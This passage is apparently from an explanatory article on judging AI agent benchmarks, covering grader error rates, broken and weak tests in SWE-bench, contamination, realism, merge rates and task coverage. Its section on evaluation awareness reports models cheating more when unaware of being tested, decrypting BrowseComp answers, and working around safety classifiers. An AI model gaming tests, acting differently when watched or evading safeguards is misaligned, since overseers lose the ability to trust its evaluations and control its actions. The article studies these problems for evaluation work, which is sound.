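The formula recovers the 30%, but it also magnifies noise. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the reported 42% is 2.2 points. Dividing by 1 − 0.25 − 0.279 = 0.471 raises it to 4.7 points, even if a and b are known exactly. Fixing a poor grader is usually better than correcting its scores.

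The error rates also have to be measured on the same kind of agent and the same tasks. An agent that phrases its answers unusually will get more false negatives than one that uses the expected format. In the WebArena-Lite audit, the share of missed successes ranged from 15.5% to 24.6% with a single model.

### Tests that are too strict or too weak

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified partly because of faulty tests. It had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

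| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check for something the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, whose name doesn't appear in the issue. A task from the mathematics library SymPy comes from a pull request that fixed three issues. The agent sees only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

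The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI audited. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit casts doubt on Epoch AI's 2025 conclusion that the benchmark's error rate was relatively low, at least for the tasks that still separate the best models. However, the audit was unlikely to find tests that are too weak, because OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed, and weak tests let models pass.

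OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A day later, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks from that benchmark, done with Claude's help. Weak tests were the most common problem. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so an agent could pass without making the requested change. Another task tests an operator called "is not one of" with the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4. The correct result is true, but the test passes only if the result is false.

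OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro itself and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1%). The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which were the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

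An agent can pass a broken task. The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or 587 of 731. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some may have been incomplete patches that passed because the tests were weak. In others, the model may have guessed what the tests required or remembered it from training. Even when the tests are sound, a project's maintainers might not merge a patch that passes.

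### Contamination by known solutions

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was contamination, which means that a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. The grader may still be correct in such a case, because the patch does fix the bug. But the pass is no longer evidence that the model could have fixed an unfamiliar bug, and the correction formula can't adjust for that.

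GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web framework involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Faulty tests therefore favour a model that can recall the original fix over an equally capable one that can't.

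OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly after seeing a short piece of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code verbatim, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of another fix from the task's identifier alone. These examples show that each model had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to its score. A model might also recall a fix under persistent questioning without using it during an ordinary attempt.

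Comparing scores on older and newer tasks within one benchmark gives a better estimate of contamination. The comparison described earlier found a significant drop for only one model, so contamination can exist without accounting for most of a score.

The same questioning produced fewer and weaker signs of contamination on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. To limit contamination in new benchmarks, OpenAI recommends password-protecting published tasks and marking them with a unique string so developers can filter them out of training data. Tasks that experts write privately are safer but cost more.

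### Passes the agent didn't earn

Agents sometimes pass without doing the task. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings for this reason before OpenAI's audit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A grader that checks only the final result can't distinguish such a pass from a real one, so somebody has to read the episodes.

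An agent can also get an unearned pass by accident. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports six successes that came from changes earlier episodes had left on the websites. Counting them as failures reversed one of the paper's conclusions. Another example is a data-analysis task that an agent can solve without opening the data. DSGym filters out such tasks.

### A checking procedure

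*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) turns these concerns into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. The first, task validity, requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The second, outcome validity, requires that the grader accepts exactly the attempts that completed the task. The third covers what a benchmark's builders should report. Contamination violates task validity, while false negatives and false positives violate outcome validity. The four steps below apply the checklist to an environment that someone else built.

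1. Run the reference solution for every task, several times. If it ever fails, the task, the grader or the setup has a fault. Where possible, try a second correct solution that takes a different route, because the reference solution can't reveal tests that accept nothing else.

2. Run an agent that does nothing and submits immediately. It should fail every task that requires work. If the benchmark includes impossible tasks, also run an agent that always reports the task as impossible, to find out how many points that answer earns.

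3. Have people judge a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures without seeing the grader's verdicts. Two people should judge some of the same episodes, so that the results show how often reviewers disagree.

4. Publish the error rates with the score.

Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks, the grader accepts 300, and people review 100 episodes from each group.

| Grader's verdict | Episodes | Reviewed | Verdict wrong | Estimated errors in the whole group |
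|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 300 | 100 | 8 | 24 |
| Rejected | 200 | 100 | 15 | 30 |

The estimated number of real successes is 300 − 24 + 30 = 306, or 61.2%. The reported 60% is close only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Reviewing the failures alone would have given 330 successes, or 66%. The false-negative rate is 30/306 = 9.8%, not the 15% of rejected episodes that were correct, and the false-positive rate is 24/194 = 12.4%. Because people reviewed only a sample, the 61.2% has a standard error of about 2 points, in addition to the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

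Checking a small sample can give false confidence in the grader. If 30 accepted episodes are checked and all prove correct, up to about 10% of all accepted episodes could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

Gan and colleagues recommend publishing the original score next to the corrected one, along with the rules for changing a verdict and the number of verdicts changed.

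## Judging realism

Even with a perfect grader, a score can be a poor guide to real work, because the task may differ from anything a user would ask for. Five questions help to judge how large the difference is:

1. World: does the agent work in software that people use, with its usual data and obstacles?
2. Task: did somebody need this done?
3. Tools: does the agent have what a worker would have, including colleagues to ask?
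4. Grading: does the grader reward what a user would accept?
5. Time scale: is the work as long as the real job?

### Seven environments compared

The table uses Online-Mind2Web as the example of a live-web test and SWE-smith as the synthetic software collection.

| Environment | World | Task | Tools | Grading | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | stand-in sites, mostly real content | written by researchers | browser, already logged in | answer and site checks | about two minutes for a person |
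| WorkArena | real product, invented data | templates that state every value | browser | mostly database checks | single operations to longer workflows |
| Online-Mind2Web | real sites, except those that strongly resist bots | written for benchmarks | browser, no Google | people or a model judge | short errands |
| MLGym-Bench | public datasets, often weak starter code | set as an exercise | command line, 30 minutes per training run | score on test data | up to about four hours per attempt |
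| ResearchGym | a published paper's code and data | a question that researchers had pursued | command line, web search, one GPU | the paper's own metrics | 12 to 24 hours per attempt |
| SWE-Gym | real projects at an old commit | real issues | command line, nobody to ask | hidden tests | probably minutes to hours for a person |
| SWE-smith | real projects | inserted bugs, issues written by a model | command line, nobody to ask | existing tests | mostly small repairs |

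No environment is the most realistic in every column. WorkArena uses real software with invented data, so it is better evidence about how agents handle awkward business software. WebArena is better evidence about searching through a large amount of messy content, because it puts real content into stand-in software. Online-Mind2Web has the most realistic world of the three, but people still wrote its tasks for a benchmark. Nobody uses the results, so nobody reports problems that a real user would notice, such as a hotel being beside a motorway.

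SWE-Gym and SWE-smith differ mainly in where their tasks come from. SWE-Gym uses real issues that somebody needed resolved, but copying an issue into an environment removes some of its context. OpenAI points out that issues and pull requests often result from long discussions between contributors and maintainers, so the description, the fix and the tests don't always match. An agent in SWE-Gym has to guess what an unclear issue means, because it can't ask the issue's author as a programmer could.

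The two research environments offer similar tools, but ResearchGym's tasks are more realistic. Its questions come from real research projects, whereas a task in the other environment is to improve an image classifier with 50% accuracy, which few researchers need to do. However, ResearchGym gives the agent the datasets, baselines and metrics, and choosing those is a large part of a research project. The original researchers also probably spent months on their projects.

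Some newer benchmarks do involve very long tasks. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) describes MirrorCode, in which agents recreate complex programs in another language without seeing the source code. Agents can complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. But the original program defines what the new one should do, and few projects of that length start with such a clear goal.

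### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

Tests can show that a patch works, but a project's maintainers also have to read and maintain the code for years. METR (2026) measured how much this matters on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed patches by five models for 95 issues. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches and didn't tell the maintainers who wrote each patch.

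The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them years before. Some of the rejections therefore reflect differences of opinion or the artificial setting. To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by the human one:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

A model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of the issues gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Averaged over the five models, the merge rate was 34.9 points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Those two gaps imply roughly these averages:

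| Measure | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| the patch passes the tests | 58% |
| maintainers would merge it | 23% |
| maintainers would merge it, adjusted | 33% |

Maintainers would merge about 40% of the models' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. The 24.2-point gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap has several causes. Some patches were ordinary false positives that passed the tests but left the issue unresolved or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were never meant to detect these problems, so better tests of the program's behaviour wouldn't close the whole gap.

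METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the code. METR also expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The review differed from normal practice too. The maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have favoured the humans.

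METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. That seems reasonable, because a check of 31 failing patches across 27 issues found valid patches for only one issue. The human baseline is a bigger source of uncertainty. It is based on 47 patches, so its standard error is about 7 percentage points, and an unadjusted rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted rate from 42% to 62%. METR's published error bars don't include this uncertainty.

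Evidence about the trend is much weaker. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The blog Entropic Thoughts fitted curves to the same data and concluded that language models hadn't become better programmers for over a year. Five models are far too few to support that. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the gap could be quite different for current models.

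### Automatic and holistic scoring

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a judgement of the whole patch, including its documentation and its own tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude passed the hidden tests in 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR's researchers reviewed 15 attempts, each at a different task, and found none that a maintainer could have merged without further work.

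Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the hidden tests had missed. Apart from faults in the main function, these problems were about as common in patches that failed the tests, so a pass was weak evidence about the rest of the work.

None of the four passing patches was mergeable, but the true share could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence, which is compatible with the 40% in the later study. The two results aren't directly comparable, because missing tests counted against a patch in 2025 but not in 2026. The 2025 tasks also came from mature projects with strict standards, and many programmers work on code where a missing documentation page wouldn't matter.

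A patch that nobody would merge can still be useful. METR's researchers estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, a third of the time the original task had taken. They describe these estimates as very rough, and reading the patch takes time too. A test score overstates how much such a patch helps, but a score that counts it as a complete failure probably understates it.

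*FrontierCode*, a benchmark by Cognition, builds maintainers' standards into the grader. Its 150 tasks come from 36 projects, whose maintainers decided which faults would block a merge (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The grader runs hidden tests and checks whether the patch changes more than it should. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests must. A language model assesses code quality.

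In one task, the agent must route all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through it and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, but the patch failed because a later change to the function could send the first line somewhere different from the rest. A maintainer could reasonably object to that, though another might accept it. In June 2026, before newer models appeared, Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

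Cognition sells a coding agent. It keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily check its graders. Its announcement also gives 81% as the reduction in false positives compared with other benchmarks in one place, and as the reduction in all grading errors in another.

Measuring people's productivity tests usefulness more directly, but it has become difficult. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR (2026) thinks the tools probably help more now, but considers the data from its new experiment unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the sample probably lacks many of the people who benefit most. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

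For research agents, the closest counterpart to the maintainers' review is the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, in which scientists rejected both of the agent's papers. People who review web episodes, as in AgentRewardBench and the WebArena-Lite audit, check only whether the agent did what it was instructed to do. A company could go further by giving an agent real requests from its help desk and counting how often employees send the work back.

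### When a model recognises the test

An unrealistic environment can also change how a model behaves, if the model can tell that it's in one. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

A model's internal activity often contains information about whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take this activity as input. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. This doesn't show that the models act on the difference, because a probe may pick up a difference in writing style that has no effect on behaviour.

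Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but how often depends heavily on the environment. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its environments. *SayDo* (2026) gave language models dangerous tasks with a simulated robot. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the model suspected a test in 19% of those that asked for a single reply and 6% of those where it controlled the robot step by step. Most of the episodes where a model suspected a test came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Although the robot's camera images didn't look like photographs, the models rarely remarked that its world was simulated, so better graphics might have made little difference.

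Most cases of awareness also produce no written remark. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns in behavioural tests showed clear signs that it was aware of being tested. Only 1.1% of turns included a written remark about it. In the other 6.5%, the signs were visible only in the model's internal activity.

Anthropic publishes such findings in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. It describes the rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and says the model doesn't always put that awareness into words. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that interpretability tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit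 transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, these percentages don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

*SayDo* offers some evidence that models act more safely when they suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, and two other open models differed in the same direction. But an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful, so the suspicion may not have caused the caution. In one episode, a model considered that the correct answer to the test might be to refuse, decided that the expected answer was probably to pour a liquid, and poured it.

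Experiments that change the model's belief are more informative. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed signs of awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a simpler method, adding one line to the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

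That result comes from a single artificial environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have reminded the model to behave well, whether or not it had already noticed the test. Still, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's other traps but exploited a flaw in an ordinary Terminal-Bench 4.0 task. Good behaviour in an obvious trap may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves during normal work.

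To see what this does to a test result, let w be the share of episodes in which the model believes it is in a test. If it misbehaves at a rate of a when it believes this and b when it doesn't, the measured rate is

w × a + (1 − w) × b

Suppose peralice's two rates, 7% and 34%, applied generally.

| Episodes in which the model believes it is in a test | Measured rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| none | 34% |
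| half | 20.5% |
| all | 7% |

If the model never suspected a test in real use, it would misbehave in 34% of comparable situations. A test that it always recognised would make it look almost five times safer. The measured rate applies to real use only if w is about the same in both, or if a and b are equal. Evaluators should therefore estimate w and, where possible, repeat part of the test after changing the model's belief about whether it is being tested.

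When a model recognises a test, its score can also stop being a valid measure of its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes the model recognising BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. In some cases it decrypted the benchmark's answers instead of finding them on the web, and those passes are weak evidence of how well it searches.

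Monitoring real use avoids the problem of building a convincing test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. But a monitor can miss misbehaviour, and this one covered only internal use. Monitoring also finds problems only after they happen, so it can't replace testing before release.

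### Why use a less realistic environment?

Artificial environments let researchers change one thing and keep everything else the same. The experiment with Fable 5.2 depended on this, since its two conditions differed only by one added line.

They also take much less labor. Cognition's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for all 150. All of SWE-smith took about half as much human work as one of those tasks. A developer who needs thousands of episodes to train a model can't realistically have a maintainer read every patch.

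Failures are also easier to diagnose in a small environment. A failed MiniWoB exercise can usually be traced to one control on the page, whereas diagnosing a failed six-day research project requires reading through hundreds of experiments.

Some tests would be harmful if they were fully realistic. Replica websites let agents take destructive actions safely, but influence campaigns are harder to test without harm. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run them and called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Using real people without their knowledge would have made the result more convincing, but it would have harmed them.

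### Which losses of realism matter

A loss of realism matters for ranking models only if it affects some models more than others. Missing advertisements or an old version of a project probably make little difference to the order, but grading can make a large difference. In METR's study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked almost equal on the tests, with 61 and 63 patches passing, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. A team that cares about readable code would want a ranking that includes code quality.

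To predict usefulness, an environment also needs tasks that come from people who needed the work and that take about as long as the real job, and a grader that reflects what those people would accept. The agent should be able to ask questions and respond to comments if a worker could. The realism of the surrounding world matters mostly where that world can stop the agent completely, for example when a site's robot check blocks it. Multiplying every coding score by METR's average ratio to correct for missing realism would be a mistake, because that ratio comes from three projects, one scaffold and models that are over a year old.

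In a safety test, it is most important that the model believes the situation is real and has the permissions and opportunities it would have in actual use. An invented task can still be useful, because one unsafe episode in an artificial environment shows that a model can behave that way under some conditions. Safe behavior throughout such a test is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the model may have noticed it was being tested.

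## Judging task coverage

The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor measure of its coverage. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, which fall into three of the 23 job families in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, has only 220 tasks, but they fall into 11 families. These figures come from *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026). WebShop, a simulated online shop, has 12,251 tasks, which fall into two families.

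The table compares the three families by the variety behind their tasks instead. WebArena and the first level of WorkArena represent the web agents.

| | WebArena | WorkArena level 1 | MLGym-Bench | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 812 | 19,912 | 13 | 2,438 |
| Templates | 241 | 33 | none, 13 separate tasks | none, each issue is separate |
| Sites or repositories | 6 sites | 1 product | separate code for each task | 11 repositories |
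| Programming languages | none needed | none needed | Python | Python |
| Subjects or research domains | shopping, forums, software projects, maps, reference | office administration | 6 domains, from vision to game theory | varied, with much data analysis |
| Stages of work | finding information, changing records | single operations, such as filling in a form | improving given code | fixing a reported issue |
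| Typical length | about 2 minutes for a person | up to 30 agent steps | half an hour to 4 hours per attempt | about 19 turns per successful attempt |

The lengths are in different units, so the comparison is rough. SWE-Gym's figure of 19 turns also comes from successful attempts by 2024 models, which mostly solved the easier issues.

### The effective number of sources

Eleven repositories offer less variety than the number suggests if most tasks come from a few of them. A simple correction is the effective number of sources,

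n = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of tasks from source i. If all sources have equal shares, n is simply the number of sources. If one source supplies nearly everything, n is close to 1.

In SWE-Gym, where pandas supplies nearly a third of the tasks, the effective number is highest if the other ten repositories divide the remaining two thirds equally, with a fifteenth each:

n = 1 / ((1/3)² + 10 × (1/15)²) = 1 / 0.156 ≈ 6.4

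SWE-Gym's 11 repositories are therefore equivalent to at most about 6.4 repositories with equal numbers of tasks. Pan and colleagues also report that only about 1% of the tasks come from bokeh, a plotting library, which lowers the maximum to 6.3.

In WebArena, 23 of the 812 tasks need the encyclopedia. Even if the other five sites split the remaining tasks equally, the six would count as only 5.3 equally used sites. MLGym-Bench has three tasks each in vision, reinforcement learning and game theory, two in language, and one each in data science and logic. Its six domains count as 13² / (9 + 9 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 5.1 equally represented domains.

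Uneven shares also affect the score. Suppose an agent resolves 50% of the pandas issues and 20% of the issues in every other repository. Its success rate over all tasks is 30%, but its average over the 11 repositories is 22.7%. The second figure better indicates how the agent would do in a new repository, though it is noisier because small repositories count as much as large ones.

The effective number measures only how evenly tasks are spread across sources. Two data-analysis libraries count as two sources even if their bugs are alike. SWE-Gym's repositories are also all popular Python projects, a similarity the effective number doesn't reflect.

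### What the environments leave out

An agent can place an order in WebArena's shop, but no money changes hands and no bank asks for confirmation. Other replicas have the same limitation, but on live shops every successful episode would cost money. Tasks that involve looking after an account for weeks are also hard to include. WebArena has none, because each reset erases whatever the agent did. AMA-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, tests memory in long tasks, which is one of the abilities such tasks would require.

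WebArena's sites are in English, so it doesn't test agents in other languages. WideSearch partly fills this gap with 200 tasks in two languages, but its agents collect information into tables. It doesn't test whether they can fill in a foreign tax form or return a purchase to a foreign shop.

For research agents, MLGym-Bench sets both the question and the measure of success. MLR-Bench lets the agent choose its own question within a topic, although language models must grade the result. Large-scale training remains a bigger gap. Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours, far more than MLGym's half-hour runs, but a cluster of 3,000 GPUs would use that up in an hour. SLDBench avoids the need for this compute by giving agents the results of more than 5,000 finished training runs. The agent has to find a formula that predicts results outside the range it was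 given. This tests reasoning about scale, but not keeping a large training run going.

In software, *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) points out that SWE-bench episodes don't include code review or deployment. SWE-Gym has the same gaps. Some newer environments cover neighbouring stages. DevOps-Gym has 733 tasks in building and operating software, and ProgramBench has agents rebuild whole programs, which involves more design than fixing a bug. Code review is less well covered. Shi and colleagues' catalogue of 93 benchmarks for Harbor has categories for new features, performance, translation between languages and build systems, but none for review.

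Unclear requirements are missing from some benchmarks partly by design. SWE-bench Verified excluded issues that reviewers found too vague, and SWE-bench Pro added missing information. Both steps make grading fairer, but they remove the work of finding out what somebody wants. TheAgentCompany, a simulated company with 175 tasks, includes some of that work because agents can communicate with simulated colleagues.

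### Comparing benchmarks with occupations

Comparing benchmarks with an outside list of occupations and work activities can reveal gaps that an author wouldn't think of. Wang and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks with one such list, O\*NET. For each task, they gave GPT-5 the instruction, a list of job families and their occupations, and a list of 41 general work activities such as "getting information", and asked it to name every entry that applied. To save money, they sampled tasks from the large benchmarks until new ones added almost no coverage, so they mapped 10,288 of 72,342 tasks. Two people also checked 90 of the tasks, and agreement was about 90%.

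The table converts Wang and colleagues' published percentages into counts. It also uses their task totals, some of which differ from those given by the environments' builders. For example, Wang and colleagues list 19 tasks for MLGym.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families touched, of 23 | Work activities touched, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| WebArena | 812 | 9 | 18 |
| MLE-bench | 82 | 8 | 8 |
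| WorkArena | 16,833 | 6 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 4 | 12 |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 3 | 7 |
| MLGym | 19 | 2 | 7 |
| WebShop | 12,251 | 2 | 5 |

A single matching task is enough to count as coverage, so these numbers measure how many job families a benchmark touches, not how thoroughly it tests each one. MLE-bench probably touches eight job families because its competitions use data from many industries. Predicting a diagnosis from a data file, for example, tests very little of a doctor's work.

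Together, the 43 benchmarks include tasks from 13 job families and 35 work activities, but the distribution is very uneven. Most tasks belong to computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the mapped examples and legal work for 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. Activities that involve other people are also rare. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to builders' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and check.

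Comparing task coverage with employment matters more for claims about "office work" or "jobs" in general than for narrower purposes. Someone who wants a coding agent, for example, has no reason to test it on legal work.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as a match. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 benchmarks, over ten times as many as Wang and colleagues, to the same 41 activities and found only 24 covered. Some of its matches are generous, too. The 21 benchmarks it lists under "assisting and caring for others" include MMLU and TruthfulQA, which are question-answering benchmarks.

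A high score under an occupation's name may reflect only a small part of the job. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the average score on tasks relevant to economists is 0.88, but those tasks cover only two of the ten work activities the study lists as relevant to the occupation.

### How much the benchmarks overlap

Shi and colleagues also used the scores from their comparison of models and scaffolds to study how much the 54 benchmarks overlap. The experiment covered 6,627 tasks and cost more than $300,000. It often used only a small sample of a benchmark's tasks, such as 98 of SWE-smith's 59,136.

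One factor, roughly the general strength of the model, explained 67% of the variation in scores. A second factor explained another 10% and separated the common scaffold, Terminus-2, from the developers' own scaffolds. The researchers then picked benchmarks one at a time, each time taking the one whose ranking of the agents was least similar to the rankings from those already picked. After 12 picks, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12.

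This suggests that a dozen benchmarks can stand in for 54 when ranking models. But a low correlation can also come from noise or technical problems. The first benchmark picked, CodePDE, has only five tasks, so luck could easily change how it ranks models. ResearchCodeBench was the hardest to predict from the other benchmarks, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.6% on it with the Terminus-2 scaffold and 86.6% with Codex. Its unusual scores therefore reflect the scaffold more than a separate research ability.

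Two benchmarks can also rank agents identically and still measure different work. If every agent scores 80 points lower on one than on the other, the scores correlate perfectly, but the higher score is a very poor estimate of the lower one.

### Harbor-Index: from 6,627 tasks to 82

Running all 54 benchmarks is too expensive for most users, so Shi and colleagues reduced the pool to the difficult tasks that make up Harbor-Index.

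| Stage | Method | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | samples from 54 benchmarks | 6,627 |
| Difficulty filter | keep tasks with at most 6 successes in 18 attempts by three leading models | 1,311 |
| Automatic audit | Gemini 3 Flash looks for unfair tests and artificial difficulty | 307 |
| Human review | 14 reviewers apply the same criteria | more than 110 |
| Panel | three senior reviewers choose for difficulty, diversity and insight | 100 |
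| Repair | reviewers fix faults and drop tasks that stay broken or become too easy | 82 |

The audits proved essential, since people rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

Harbor-Index is cheap to run and covers a range of formats. A full run of GPT-5.5 in Codex, which had the highest success rate at 28.0%, cost $178. The 82 tasks are spread unevenly across 29 benchmarks, giving variety equivalent to 19.5 equally represented benchmarks. The seven subject areas are equivalent to only 4.3 equally represented areas, because 31 of the tasks are about software.

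None of the starting pool's 632 tasks in finance, law, medicine and spreadsheets are in the final set. The dropped benchmarks include FinanceAgent, which Shi and colleagues had found especially hard to predict from the others. Only five of their 12 least redundant benchmarks have a task in Harbor-Index. The pool never included work on interactive websites, such as WebArena's, and the researchers left out SWE-Gym, MLGym-Bench and OSWorld to save time and computing costs.

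### What selection can distort

Harbor-Index keeps the hardest tasks, so a 28% success rate on it doesn't mean that the agent fails 72% of ordinary tasks. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark that also keeps the hardest items, warns that its scores reflect each language's most difficult items, not a fixed standard.

Selecting tasks by difficulty can also be unfair to the models used for filtering. The failures of three models determined which tasks stayed, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, later scored 13.4% on the filtered set. Some of Gemini's failures during filtering were due to chance or to weaknesses specific to it. GPT-5.5 wasn't directly used in the filtering, so its chance failures couldn't add tasks to the set.

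Scores on small task sets are also noisy. GPT-5.5 completed 23 of the 82 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 17. If we treat the two results as independent, the difference of 7.3 percentage points has a standard error of 6.7, so it could easily be chance.

Selecting tasks by difficulty can help rank models. In a translation experiment, *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) found that difficult texts did this better than randomly chosen ones.

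Another approach is to select tasks by discrimination, which is how well a task separates strong models from weak ones. *DatBench* (2026) measures this with the point-biserial correlation,

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(q(1 − q))

where M₁ is the average overall score of the models that completed the task, M₀ is the average for those that failed it, s is the standard deviation of all the overall scores, and q is the share of models that completed the task.

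Suppose four models have overall scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, so s = 22.4. If only the two strongest complete a bug fix, r = (70 − 30)/22.4 × 0.5 = 0.89. If only the two weakest complete a code review, r = −0.89. DatBench treats tasks with a negative r as anomalies and adds them last. That makes sense if the code review's grader is faulty. But if the models that are best at fixing bugs are worse at reviewing code, leaving out the review hides a difference that a broader benchmark should measure. A person should look at such tasks before removing them.

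Builders often defend a small subset of tasks by showing that it ranks models almost as the full benchmark does. Shi and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.92 with only three tasks per benchmark. However, they chose those tasks using the same agents they then ranked, and the models ranged from very weak to very strong. DatBench warns that even uninformative samples can recover the ranking when models differ this much in ability. A subset may also rank new models less accurately. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) chose 100 questions from a mathematics benchmark using Qwen2.5 models and tested them on Qwen3 models. Agreement with the full ranking fell to 0.75 (1 means the same order).

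### Breadth or depth

With a fixed number of episodes, covering more kinds of work means testing each one less thoroughly. Suppose an evaluator can run 400 episodes and the agent succeeds about half the time.

| Kinds of work | Episodes for each | Standard error for each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 100 | 5.0 points |
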